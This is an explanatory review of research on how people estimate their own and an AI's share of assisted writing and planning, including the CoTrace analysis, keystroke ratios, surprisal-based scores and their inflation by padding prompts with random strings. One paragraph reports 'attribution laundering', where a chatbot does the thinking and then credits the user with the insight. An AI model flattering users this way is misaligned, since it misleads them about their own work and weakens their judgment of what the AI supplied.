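# How people judge their own and an AI's share of assisted work, and whether showing them an analysis changes it

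## What does it mean to misjudge one's share of AI-assisted work?

People now write essays, code and plans with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and form some idea of how much of the result was their own work. Researchers in human-computer interaction have begun to compare those ideas with records of what happened. They also ask whether seeing such a record changes people's minds, and whether that makes them better at deciding when to accept what an AI produces. Comparing people's ideas with the records is hard because "how much did I do?" has several reasonable meanings, and people rarely say which one they have in mind.

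*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel et al., 2026) starts with two students, here called Tess and Dan. Tess develops an essay over twenty turns with an AI. She types every word, but the AI proposes the central thesis and restructures the key paragraphs. Dan dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the AI as a typist.

Suppose the two essays come out word for word the same. Any method that uses only the finished text must then give the same answer for both, so a teacher who has only the essays cannot know which student did what. Finding out who wrote the words helps only partly, because judging by wording alone credits Tess with all of her essay and Dan with none of his, even though Dan decided what his essay would argue and Tess largely did not.

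These procedures are output-based measures, which infer each party's contribution from the finished text, either alone or compared with the prompt or the AI's suggestions. The alternative is a process-level analysis, which works out who did what from a record of the whole interaction. A teacher usually doesn't have that record.

### Setting the goals and carrying them out

Tess and Dan did different kinds of work. Goal shaping means proposing or changing what the work should achieve or which conditions it must meet. Execution means carrying the work out, for instance by drafting, coding or searching. Tess did the execution while the AI did much of the goal shaping, and the reverse was true for Dan.

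Real collaborations are messier, and describing them requires a smaller unit than "the goal". Suppose the essay is about whether a town should close its high street to cars. The overall goal is to argue for closing it, which includes narrower conditions such as answering the shopkeepers' objections, mentioning a town that has tried it, and staying under 1,500 words. A requirement is the smallest condition on the result that a reader can check with a yes or no. Requirements are useful because each one was introduced somewhere in the conversation, so one can look for the message it came from. CoTrace, the software that Kim and colleagues built, automates this search.

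Some goal shaping is harder to see in the transcript. Suppose the AI asks Dan whether shopkeepers will mind, and Dan, who hadn't thought about shopkeepers, tells it to add a paragraph on them. Dan stated the requirement, but the AI's question led him to it. This is indirect influence, an action by one party that leads the other to state a requirement, and it means the AI may have contributed more than even Dan's instructions suggest. Dan can influence the AI in the same way, as when a vague remark of his leads it to formulate a precise condition. The transcript doesn't settle how much a well-timed question should count, so whoever designs the measure has to decide.

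### Wrong compared with what?

A contribution share is the part of a piece of work that a stated measure assigns to the person or to the AI. Perceived contribution is a person's own estimate of how much they, or the AI, contributed. For example, *PeerPen* (2026) quotes a user of a writing assistant for online mental-health support who called the collaboration "about a 50-50 effort". Nobody can judge whether that estimate is correct until someone specifies what is being measured.

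Contribution miscalibration is a person's estimate of their share of the work minus their share by a stated measure. In an invented example, Tess thinks she did 80 per cent of her essay. She typed every word, so if the measure is words typed, her share is 100 per cent and she underestimated it by 20 points. But the AI introduced seven of the essay's ten requirements, so if the measure is requirements, her share is 30 per cent and she overestimated it by 50 points. The same reversal happens whenever an estimate lies between the shares that two measures give. A claim that people overestimate their part in AI-assisted work therefore needs to name the measure.

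The subtraction also needs both numbers to be in the same units. Many studies ask for ratings on a scale, say from 1 to 5, and a 4 has no agreed equivalent in per cent. A change in such a rating after a person sees new information may well be informative, but it does not by itself show that the person has moved closer to a measured share.

There may be no way to measure each contributor's true share of the work. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave a reason for this doubt in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), a paper on what genetics can and cannot say about nature and nurture. He imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, their contributions can fairly be measured by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin's general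 claim is that a single event can be divided among its causes only if they are fully independent, because when causes interact, no quantity of the event belongs to each of them.

Tess's essay resembles the wall with mortar. It would have been a different essay without the AI's thesis, and it would not exist without Tess. If each party gets credit for everything that would be missing without it, the two shares add up to more than the whole. Lewontin also complained that the statistical method geneticists used to get around this difficulty replaced the original question, almost unnoticed, with one about variation across a population. The same substitution is easy to make here. A count of who introduced which requirements correctly describes where the requirements came from, but it becomes misleading when a reader takes it for the fraction of the essay that is "really" Tess's.

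An estimate like Tess's can still be miscalibrated, because it depends on two things, and only the second is a matter of convention. The first is her account of what happened, such as who proposed the thesis and who thought of the shopkeepers. The second is how much weight she gives each contribution, such as a thesis compared with 1,500 words of prose. If Tess says the thesis was her idea, but the log shows that the AI proposed it before she had mentioned anything like it, she is wrong about what happened, whatever weights anyone prefers. If she remembers the AI's proposal correctly and still says 80 per cent because she thinks writing is the hard part, no fact in the log contradicts her.

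*Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that earlier studies of AI-assisted writing relied on surveys and interviews about people's impressions, and that few examined impressions and measured contributions together. It calls the measured side "actual" authorship, which seems too strong a word for any single measure. Kim and colleagues more carefully describe their scores as analytical estimates and decline to treat them as the truth about responsibility or acceptable use of AI.

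### Forgetting, not noticing, and counting differently

A person's estimate may differ from a measured share because of the account of events or because of the weights. The account can be wrong in two ways, so there are three sources of disagreement.

A person may misjudge their share because they forget where an idea came from. Tess knew on Monday that the thesis came from the AI, but by Friday she remembers the thesis and not its source. Psychologists call the process of working out where a memory came from "source monitoring". *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) treats who had an idea and who elaborated it as separate things to remember, and Tess could easily remember one and forget the other.

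A person may also never have noticed what the AI contributed. Dan may not realize that the AI's question about shopkeepers prompted his own instruction, in which case he has nothing to forget. The AI's replies can make this worse. *Dead Cognitions* (2026) uses the term "attribution laundering" for exchanges in which the model does substantial thinking and then congratulates the user on the insight. A user who reads "your point about the shopkeepers is excellent" has a written record that wrongly credits him with the idea. The essay argues its case without measuring how often this happens.

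Failing to notice the AI's contribution and forgetting it later are hard to tell apart. According to *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry, anything that disrupts the storing of an event's details will harm later judgments about its source, and divided attention is one such disruption. Someone who half-noticed the AI's suggestion while thinking about the next paragraph falls somewhere between the two. Timing can roughly separate them. A mistake already present a minute after the conversation is probably due more to not noticing, while one that appears only after a week looks like forgetting.

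A person's estimate may also differ because they use another standard for what counts. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) describes three dimensions of a contribution: the type of content, the amount of it, and initiative, meaning whether a party acted unprompted or on request and whether it supplied actual content or only recommendations. Someone who cares about amount will side with Tess, since she produced all the text. Dan has a much stronger claim to his essay if the standard is initiative. Two people who use different standards can therefore agree about every line of a transcript and still report different numbers.

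These sources call for different remedies. A plain transcript may be enough for someone who has forgotten what happened. It will help less if the person overlooked an indirect influence, because they can miss it again on a second reading. They may need an analysis that connects the AI's question to the later instruction. If the person and the analyst apply different standards, there is no error for more evidence about the conversation to correct. The person could still adopt the analyst's standard after seeing it explained, and their estimate would then change just as it would if they had learned a new fact, so the number alone doesn't show which of these happened.

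### Credit, ownership and responsibility

Some other statements about assisted work sound like estimates of a share but aren't. Credit is the recognition that a person thinks each party deserves. Tess may grant that the AI supplied the thesis and still think that software deserves no thanks for it. He and colleagues use the word "attribution" for the visible recognition that the author of a work receives. In ghostwriting, that recognition can go to someone who didn't do the writing.

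Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, trace it to motives such as feeling effective, expressing one's identity and having a place of one's own. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), it can develop through perceived control, intimate knowledge of the thing, and investing oneself in it. Dan had control, while Tess has the knowledge and the investment because she wrote every sentence, so each could sincerely say "this essay is mine" for a different reason. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, draw a useful distinction between owning the vision for a project and owning its execution. They also separate ownership from willingness to disclose the use of AI, since a person can be proud of a piece of work and still prefer not to mention the chatbot.

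Responsibility follows yet another rule. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) summarises the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which expects an author to have contributed significantly to the conception of the work or the analysis of data, drafted or critically revised it, approved the final version, and taken responsibility for all of it. The AI arguably meets the conception criterion in Tess's essay and the drafting criterion in Dan's, but it doesn't meet the responsibility criterion in either. He and colleagues report that the journal *Nature* refuses to list language models as authors for much the same reason, because authors are accountable for their work and nobody can effectively hold a model to account. If the essay contains a false statement about the high street, the student who handed it in is fully responsible for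 it, even if a measure gives the AI 70 per cent of the work.

The law offers no neutral definition of a person's share, because countries differ. According to He and colleagues, in early 2025 United States copyright protected only the human portions of a co-created work, while British law gave a computer-generated work to whoever had made the "arrangements necessary" for its creation. Dan, who arranged everything and wrote nothing, would presumably have a stronger claim under British law.

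### Knowing who did what, and knowing when to accept it

Besides judging how much they and the AI each contributed, people who work with AI must decide, many times in a single conversation, when to accept what it says. Getting better at the first judgment may not make someone better at the second, though Kim and colleagues give helping users calibrate their reliance on AI as one reason for measuring contributions.

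*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) treats reliance as the observable behaviour of following or using an AI's advice. Trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on decisions made with AI advice, insist on separating it from reliance. A person can distrust a system and still have to use it. Overtrust means trusting an AI more than its reliability on the task warrants. Reliance calibration means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires telling the two cases apart. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well on average, but by this definition Raees and Papangelis would not call the reliance appropriate, because the person is merely complying.

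A contribution share does not show who was right. Suppose the AI supplied eight of the ten factual claims in Dan's essay. Its share of the claims is 80 per cent whether all eight are true or three are false, but Dan should have accepted all eight in the first case and rejected three in the second.

The record of a collaboration also usually lacks what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that the person can make a prediction before seeing the AI's recommendation, and its benchmark is the best possible combination of the information in the two. If Dan believed that shops lose trade when cars disappear, but kept the AI's claim that trade goes up, he relied on the AI. If he had believed all along that trade goes up, he and the AI would merely have agreed, though the essay would contain the same sentence and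 the log could show the same exchange. A tally of contributions can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't include what Dan thought beforehand. For much of what an AI proposes, such as a thesis or a structure, it also isn't clear what would count as being right.

It is also not obvious whether people should rely on the AI more or less once their estimate is corrected. If Tess learns that the AI shaped most of her argument, she might decide to do more of the thinking herself next time, or she might conclude that the AI is good at this and hand over more. Either could be sensible, depending on how good the AI's arguments are, which her share of the work doesn't measure.

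The details of the breakdown may be more useful. If an analysis shows Dan that the claim about trade came from the AI and that he never questioned it, he knows which sentence to check before he hands the essay in. He still has to check it against a source other than the AI.

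## How can the human and AI shares be measured?

The simplest way to measure a student's share of an essay is to count the words the student typed and the words that came from the AI. This requires a record of the editing, because the finished essay doesn't show which words the student pasted. For *NIRVANA*, Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026) collected such records from 77 college students in the United States, who wrote an essay about what people lose when machines replace them. The students worked in an editor with ChatGPT built in, which they could use as much or as little as they liked, and the software logged every keystroke, paste and question.

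### Counting words

Jelson and colleagues calculated two ratios from four counts: the words the student added (HA), the student's own words that the student later deleted (HD), the words the student pasted from ChatGPT (GP), and the pasted words that the student later deleted (GD). The Human Contribution Ratio is the fraction of the final essay that the student typed:

HCR = (HA − HD) / [(HA − HD) + (GP − GD)]

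Suppose a student writes 400 words, asks ChatGPT to polish them, deletes her draft and pastes in a polished version of 420 words. None of her typing survives, so her HCR is 0, even though the argument and the structure are hers. Jelson and colleagues designed the Human Edit Ratio for cases like this one. It is the student's share of all the adding and deleting that happened along the way:

HER = (HA + HD + GD) / (HA + HD + GP + GD)

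The same student now gets 800/1,220, or about 0.66. Deleting counts as human work, even when the deleted words were ChatGPT's, on the grounds that choosing what to remove is a decision about the essay. As a result, someone who types and erases 1,000 words of false starts, then pastes in a 400-word essay by ChatGPT, gets an HER of 0.83 even though they wrote none of the final text.

Jelson and colleagues used the two ratios together to sort the students into four groups with a clustering algorithm.

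| Group | Students | Mean HCR | Mean HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead Authors | 37 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Collaborators | 15 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Drafters | 11 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Vibe Writers | 14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Drafters and Vibe Writers both handed in essays that were almost entirely pasted text, but the Drafters had first written something themselves.

Neither ratio is a good measure of who contributed the ideas. When Jelson and colleagues replayed individual sessions, they found that one of the Lead Authors had pasted the assignment into ChatGPT, taken ideas from the reply and then written the essay alone. One of the Collaborators had done little more than adjust the style of a draft by ChatGPT, and had adopted the perspective ChatGPT picked from the assignment's three. A teacher who cares about who did the thinking might well reverse these two labels.

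In the opening example, both ratios are 1 for Tess, who typed everything, and 0 for Dan if he pasted the AI's text and left it unchanged. A researcher without a keystroke log can still estimate where the wording came from. Jo and Raghavan (2026) did this in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* by searching the final text for runs of words that first appeared in an AI reply, but this method has the same problem with ideas as the ratios do.

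### How much does the prompt explain?

Dan would object to word counts on the grounds that his instructions determined most of the essay. In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that takes instructions into account. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear in a text gives the model's probability for the whole text. The text's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

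Let y be the finished text and x the person's prompt. I(y) is the surprisal of the text to a model that hasn't seen the prompt, and I(y|x) is its surprisal to a model that has. The difference between them, which Xie and colleagues write as I(x;y), is the amount of surprise that the prompt removes. They define the human contribution as the fraction removed:

φ = I(x;y) / I(y) = [I(y) − I(y|x)] / I(y)

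If a text has a surprisal of 200 bits without the prompt and 120 bits with it, the prompt accounts for 80 of the 200 bits, so φ is 0.4. Dan's hundred turns of precise instructions should make his essay fairly predictable and give him a high score, although he wrote none of the prose. A student who types "write an essay about cars in town centres" should get a low score.

Xie and colleagues tested φ on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents, with 2,000 originals of each kind. They had language models write new texts from prompts that contained the complete original to polish, a summary of it, its title, or, except for poems, only its subject. The scores generally fell in that order, as they should if φ tracks how much the person supplied. The score also fell when a model wrote a longer text from the same title, which makes sense for a share but means that the same human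 contribution can get different scores.

Xie and colleagues also compared φ with human judgment. Three annotators looked at 1,500 pairs of texts with their prompts and chose the text in each pair with the higher human contribution. The majority choice agreed with φ for 95.93 per cent of the pairs, but the test's design made agreement more likely. It included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which removed the hard cases. The instructions also defined human contribution as the proportion of the output's information that came from the human input, which is what φ is meant to calculate. The test therefore shows that φ matches people's sense of how much information a prompt supplied, but it can't show that this is what people mean when they talk about who contributed what. Xie and colleagues warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality.

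Often nobody has kept the prompt, so Xie and colleagues estimate the minimum share that the person must have supplied. They assume that the text's average surprisal per token, given the missing prompt, was at most b, a threshold they set from samples of the model's ordinary output. Any surprisal above b must then have come from the person, so the estimate is 1 − b/s, where s is the text's average surprisal per token without the prompt. Since b is fixed for a given model, the estimate depends only on how unusual the text is. It agreed with the same annotators in 92.87 per cent of the pairs.

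### Raising the score with random strings

Some people will try to manipulate a measure that decides grades or copyright claims. Xie and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, adding an instruction to use rare words and adding one to mimic human writing. Both instructions tell the model how to write but not what to say, and neither changed the scores much.

In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) found that it works to put a few random identifiers, such as PX-7A9-A11, into the prompt and ask the model to copy them into the article. A model can predict such a string almost perfectly if it has seen the prompt, but has almost no chance of guessing it otherwise.

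In the example above, suppose the user adds 100 bits of random identifiers to the prompt and the AI copies them. The text's surprisal without the prompt rises from 200 to 300 bits. Its surprisal given the prompt is still about 120 bits, because the copied strings add almost no surprisal. The score rises to 180/300, or 0.6, even though the user has added only meaningless strings.

Amin and colleagues explain the effect with an identity they call the credit ledger. The φ of a whole text is the average of the φ of its parts, weighted by each part's share of the surprisal. Here the article has two-thirds of the surprisal and scores 0.4, and the identifiers have one-third and score about 1, so the average is 0.6. The calculation doesn't use the length or importance of a passage. The identity also implies that padding raises the score most where it was low. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, adding identifiers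 to articles written from a title or a subject raised the score by about 14 points out of 100, while adding the same identifiers to a polished human draft did not change it.

In the main experiment, seven language models wrote articles from the titles of 300 news items, once from the title alone and once with eight identifiers to include. The articles with identifiers scored 13 to 27 points higher on average, depending on the model. In a comparison of 30 items, adding the identifiers to the title raised the score more than adding a summary of the article's key ideas did (20 points against 17).

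Padded and unpadded articles are different texts, so some of the gain could come from differences in the writing. To check this, Amin and colleagues scored each padded article twice, once with the full prompt and once with the identifiers removed from the prompt but not from the article. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average human share fell from 85 per cent with the full prompt to 15 per cent without the identifiers. Across the seven models, the drop ranged from 51 to 84 points, and it occurred in 2,097 of 2,100 cases. An AI company that kept the full prompt would therefore measure a much higher human share in the same articles than a teacher who had seen only the request for an article.

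The version that needs no prompt did no better. Appending eight identifiers raised its estimate of the minimum human contribution from 0.36 to 0.68 on average, only because random strings are unusual.

One could argue that φ is right to count the identifiers, because the person did supply that information. In a laboratory protocol, an identifier might be the most important detail. Amin and colleagues accept this but answer that in a news story the identifiers change no event, claim or argument. I(x;y) is computed correctly in all these cases, but it measures something different from what a teacher or an editor wants to know.

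The attack's practical importance is less clear. Anyone reading an article full of strings like PX-7A9-A11 would notice them, and when Amin and colleagues tried subtler changes, such as required rare words and swapped synonyms, the gains were small or absent. They also had each model score its own articles, which may make the scores unusually sensitive to exact strings. But honest prompts are scored the same way. A user who pastes in twenty street names may get more credit than one who supplies the thesis in a plain sentence, because street names are harder to guess.

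### Who wrote the prompt?

Even a perfect measure of how much the prompt determined the essay would not show who wrote the prompt. Suppose Dan's record contains a long, detailed prompt that would justify a human share of 0.8 if he wrote it. If he instead asked another chatbot for the whole plan and pasted it in, his contribution to the prompt and the essay would be 0, even though both texts would be identical to the ones in the first case.

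A method that uses only this record must give the same estimate in both cases. An estimate of 0.8 is right in one case and off by 0.8 in the other. An estimate of 0.4 has the smallest worst-case error, since it is off by 0.4 in both. Amin and colleagues state the general result that if the same record fits one history in which the person contributed c₁ and another in which they contributed nothing, any estimate based on the record alone is wrong by at least c₁/2 in one of them.

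This bound is an arithmetic worst case, so the average error may be small if hardly anyone pastes in prompts from elsewhere. But a more capable model can't remove the problem, because it can learn only what people usually do, not what Dan did. Amin and colleagues conclude that claims about a particular document need a provenance record, a stored history of the prompts, suggestions, choices and edits behind it. The problem is worse for a teacher than for Dan, who presumably knows whether he pasted the plan.

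### What would the model have written anyway?

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, handle the missing prompt differently, by comparing a document with what a language model would have produced from a description of the task alone. Their motivating example is a peer reviewer who finds the flaws in a paper and has an AI expand her notes into a full review. Nearly all the words are the AI's, but the AI would not have found those flaws if someone had just told it to review the paper.

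Their method first extracts the document's content, for instance as a list of claims. A language model writes a new document from the list, and the software measures how improbable this reconstruction is under a model given only the task description. It does the same for a document written from the task description alone, then removes more and more of the extracted content until a statistical test can no longer distinguish the two sets of scores. The final score is the fraction of the content removed. Because the software scores only reconstructions, the style of the original wording should affect this score much less than it affects φ.

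This measure seems closer to what people mean by a contribution of ideas, but it is still based on output, so it can't distinguish Tess's contribution from Dan's. It also gives a person little credit for an idea the model would have produced too. If Tess had worked out an ordinary thesis by herself, that work would not show up.

### Following requirements through a conversation

CoTrace, the software by Kim and colleagues, traces each requirement back through the conversation. It does this in four stages, using language models for nearly all of the reading and judging.

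In the first stage, the software cuts the conversation into blocks of four turns, and a model splits every message into actions, such as requesting, suggesting or drafting. The model labels each action as shaping, execution or other. It also identifies the outcomes the person and the AI are trying to produce, such as the whole essay or an outline for it.

The second stage finds the requirements for each outcome, links them to the actions that created them, and records later revisions and deletions. The model is instructed to count only binding, explicit conditions as requirements, so "maybe mention a town that has tried it" would not qualify.

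The third stage measures how much actions influenced each requirement. The software compares the turn in which a requirement first appeared with all the earlier turns and keeps only those with similar enough text. A model then scores the actions in these turns. An action that explicitly creates or changes the requirement has a direct influence and scores 4 or 5, while one that only supplies context leading to it has an indirect influence and scores from 1 to 3. Actions in the turn where the requirement first appears score 5. The model also scores later actions that carry out the requirement, so CoTrace can credit execution.

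The fourth stage adds up the scores:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ 1[role(a) = ρ] · I(a → r)

Here p is the person or the AI, ρ is a role (shaping or execution) and r is a requirement. The sum runs over all of p's actions a, and I(a → r) is the influence score of action a on requirement r. (I does not mean surprisal here.) The bracket equals 1 if the action has role ρ and 0 otherwise, so M is the total influence that one party had on one requirement in one role. Each party's share of a role is its M summed over all requirements, divided by the total for both parties.

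In an invented example, a short conversation about the high-street essay contains two requirements. The first is that the essay must answer the shopkeepers' objections. The user hints at this by remarking that some people in town won't like the idea, which scores 3, and the AI proposes the requirement, which scores 5. The second is a length limit. The user later instructs the AI to stay under 1,500 words, which scores 5.

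| Requirement | User's shaping score | AI's shaping score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the shopkeepers' objections | 3 | 5 |
| Stay under 1,500 words | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5 |

The AI's share of goal shaping is 5/13, or about 38 per cent. If the AI also writes the whole essay, its share of execution is 100 per cent. Someone who asks "how much of this did the AI do?" can get either answer, and CoTrace reports the two roles separately.

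Another designer could reasonably make different choices and get a figure other than 38 per cent for the same conversation. If the hint scored 1, the AI's share would be 5/11, or 45 per cent. If the model split the user's remark into two hints that scored 3 each, it would be 5/16, or 31 per cent. If the model labelled the remark as "other", because it only gave information, the remark would drop out of the shaping total and the AI's share would be half. The scores from 1 to 5 rank how strong an influence was. Adding them treats a hint and a proposal as amounts of the same thing, which Lewontin objected to when he compared mortar with bricks. The sum can also give a word limit as much weight as the thesis.

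Still, CoTrace can distinguish Tess's case from Dan's. It credits the AI with Tess's thesis because the AI proposed it in the chat, regardless of who typed the essay.

### What 638 conversations look like

Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 publicly shared conversations with commercial chatbots, which covered programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People accounted for 75–89 per cent of the goal shaping and the models for 96–99 per cent of the execution, depending on the type of task. By this measure, most of these users resemble Dan much more than Tess.

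CoTrace's figure for execution covers only what happens in the chat. If Tess writes her essay in a word processor and uses the chatbot for advice, the log contains none of her drafting. The models did nearly all the execution inside these conversations, but people may have done a good deal more outside them.

In shaping the goals, the models rarely set the overall objective, contributed more to sub-tasks, and contributed most to individual requirements. In one comparison, chatbots introduced 33 per cent of the requirements in academic writing, 38 per cent in planning and 47 per cent in data analysis. A user may correctly remember choosing the topic and the main argument without realizing that a third of the requirements came from the AI.

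Kim and colleagues give two different figures for the models' share of goal shaping. Their abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, puts it at only about 10 per cent "at the macro level". The abstract of the current preprint gives 11–26 per cent and leaves that phrase out. The earlier figure may refer only to the broadest goals, or the analysis may have changed between versions. Either way, the claim that AI does 10 per cent of goal shaping is not safe to repeat without qualification.

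To see how indirect influence happens, Kim and colleagues also classified by hand 30 requirements that users had stated. Of these, 18 followed something the AI had supplied, such as a draft, a plan or some background. Typically the user read a draft, noticed something missing or wrong, and asked for it to be added or fixed. The sample is small, and they could not classify 5 of the 30.

How people use a model also affects its share. In simulations where language models played both the user and the assistant, making the simulated user's instructions vague raised the proportion of requirements created by the AI from 30.65 to 69.64 per cent. This 39-point rise is larger than the rise within either of the two settings tested, which was about 32 points when the assistant had to send a message before using a tool and 18 points when it could act without sending a message.

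Even when the instructions weren't vague, assistants that had to send a message before acting contributed directly to 42.9 per cent of the requirements, compared with 24.5 per cent for those that could act silently. This probably helps explain why, in logs of real people working with more autonomous agents, the AI introduced only about 5 per cent of the requirements in writing. An agent that works without discussing it states fewer requirements, though it may be making just as many decisions.

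The number of requirements created in a simulated session had essentially no correlation with the quality of the output (−0.002). The real conversations involved models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the shares may be different today.

### How accurate is CoTrace?

One of CoTrace's authors checked samples of its output from 37 conversations by hand and judged 96.6 per cent of the extracted goals, 92.2 per cent of the requirements and 95.1 per cent of the influence labels to be correct. The check is not ideal, because the author helped to build the system and no one else checked the samples.

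A bigger problem is that the author checked only what CoTrace had extracted. Suppose a conversation contains twenty requirements and CoTrace finds ten of them, all correctly described. It would score 100 per cent on this test despite missing half the requirements. The omissions could easily favour one party. If an AI's question prompts a requirement worded quite differently, the similarity filter in the third stage may remove the question before it reaches the model that judges influence. If CoTrace often loses such influences, it will understate the AI's share.

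The known errors somewhat support that worry, because six of the nine mistakes in the influence labels credited the wrong party. Kim and colleagues describe cases in which the user stated a broad goal and the AI worked out the concrete requirements, but CoTrace gave the main shaping role to the user.

The ten participants in CoTrace's user study also rated the analyses of their own conversations, with average agreement above 4 out of 5. They were well placed to spot false claims about what they had said, but omissions were harder to catch, since a person who didn't notice the AI's hint at the time may not notice that the analysis leaves it out.

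Kim and colleagues tested how much errors affect the results by adding random ones to the data, including dropped requirements and swapped speakers. Even with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, people still dominated shaping and models still dominated execution in all 300 trials, and the models' shaping share moved by only 0.7 points. This supports the broad pattern across 638 conversations, where random errors largely cancel out. It is little evidence that the shares are reliable for a single conversation with a dozen requirements, or when errors consistently favour the user.

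The scores also depend on which model is the judge. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for most of the judging and compared its scores for the users' shaping with those of three other models. The Spearman correlation with GPT-5.2, which measures how similarly two judges rank the conversations, was 0.84 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.82 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.63 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These correlations can overstate how well the judges agree, for two reasons. Two judges can rank the conversations identically and still give different shares for every one, for instance if one always gives the user 20 points more. Also, all the judges used the requirements that GPT-5.2 had already extracted.

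When the other models extracted the requirements themselves, they agreed less with GPT-5.2. Their grouping of actions by requirement overlapped with GPT-5.2's by 70 per cent for Claude, 56 per cent for the larger Llama model and 28 per cent for the smaller one. The smaller model found about 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2 and traced 77 per cent of them to the AI, against 37 per cent for GPT-5.2. The weakest judge is an unlikely choice for serious use, but a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how much it depends on the model used as judge.

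The bound that Amin and colleagues proved also applies to CoTrace. If Dan pastes in a plan from another chatbot, CoTrace will credit him with every requirement in it. CoTrace uses a transcript, which is longer than a single prompt but doesn't record where his messages came from.

Logs don't record thinking that a person never types. A user who spends twenty minutes comparing three itineraries before typing "the second one" leaves the same words in the log as a user who picked it at random. One participant in the user study had asked the AI for travel ideas, compared them and picked some. The analysis gave this person no credit for execution, and they objected that "it doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items". Jelson and colleagues acknowledge that their Human Edit Ratio has the same gap, because it can't measure planning or the decision whether to use what ChatGPT wrote.

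## Do people judge their own share accurately?

A researcher could test Tess's judgment directly by asking her to estimate her share on a stated measure and comparing her estimate with the log. Few studies do this. Researchers more often ask people whether they used the AI, what they used it for or who was in charge, and compare the answers with some feature of the text or the log. These comparisons can reveal mistakes but rarely show how large they are.

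### Two tasks about a short story

For *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) recruited 54 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and excluded seven who had used other AI tools. The remaining 47 read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", about two friends, Bob and Jimmy, who have agreed to meet again after two decades. By then Bob is a wanted man and Jimmy is a policeman.

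Each person did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. In the analysis task, they judged whether Bob was wise to keep the appointment. In the synthesis task, they rewrote the final scene from Jimmy's point of view. The suggestion for the analysis was a complete one-paragraph answer, while the suggestion for the rewrite was only a five-stage outline, with stages such as Jimmy's emotions on arriving and his reaction to seeing Bob. Welzel and Vincent varied the order of the tasks and which one came with a suggestion.

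They then compared every text with the AI's suggestion for the same task, using four measures. The simplest is the Jaccard similarity. If A is the set of different words in the person's text and B is the set in the suggestion, it is the number of words found in both divided by the number found in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The measure of structure reduces each word to its dictionary form, labels its part of speech, and compares how often these labelled words occur. It still depends heavily on vocabulary, so it only partly measures structure. For meaning, a language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score reflects how closely the two lists point in the same direction. For tone, software labels each sentence positive, negative or neutral and compares the labels.

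Two people who write about Bob will use many of the same words even if neither has seen the AI's suggestion. Welzel and Vincent therefore also scored the similarity between the suggestion and texts by people who had never seen it. Across both tasks, similarity of meaning averaged 0.676 for assisted texts and 0.642 for unassisted ones, so the 0.676 does not mean the AI supplied two-thirds of the content.

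| Similarity to the suggestion | Analysis, unassisted | Analysis, with AI | Rewrite, unassisted | Rewrite, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (Jaccard) | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Tone | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

The suggestion's influence was clearer when it was a full answer than when it was an outline. In the analysis task, which used a full answer, people who saw the suggestion wrote texts significantly closer to it in vocabulary, structure and tone (p = 0.003, 0.022 and 0.002). In the rewriting task, which used an outline, only the difference in tone was significant (p = 0.021). Welzel and Vincent treat all these tests as exploratory, and only the results for vocabulary and tone in the analysis task would remain significant after a strict correction for running eight tests.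 They also can't tell whether the format or the task explains the difference, because each task used only one format.

Even the clearest differences are small. If a text and the suggestion together contain 200 distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.128 means they share about 26 words, compared with 21 for the average unassisted text. The scores also overlap. Assuming they follow a bell curve, a random unassisted analysis would be closer to the AI's vocabulary than a random assisted one about a quarter of the time. So the measures can show that the suggestion influenced the group, but they give little information about how much it influenced a particular writer.

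### What the writers said they had used

After the assisted task, Welzel and Vincent asked people two open-ended questions about whether and how they had used the suggestion, and whether they would have done the task differently without it. One researcher sorted the answers into categories without a preset list, and the other reviewed the result. They did not check how consistently two people would sort the same answers.

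Most people acknowledged that the suggestion had some influence on them. Of the 47 people, 37 said they had used it. Among those 37, 22 mentioned that it gave them direction, and 10 mentioned its wording or paraphrasing it. Of all 47, 28 indicated that they would have answered differently without it.

However, their reports don't match the similarity scores very well. Welzel and Vincent's published averages imply that 24 people had the suggestion for the analysis and 23 for the rewrite. Only 15 of the 24 reported using it for the analysis, where it measurably affected the texts, while 22 of the 23 reported using it for the rewrite, where it had little measurable effect.

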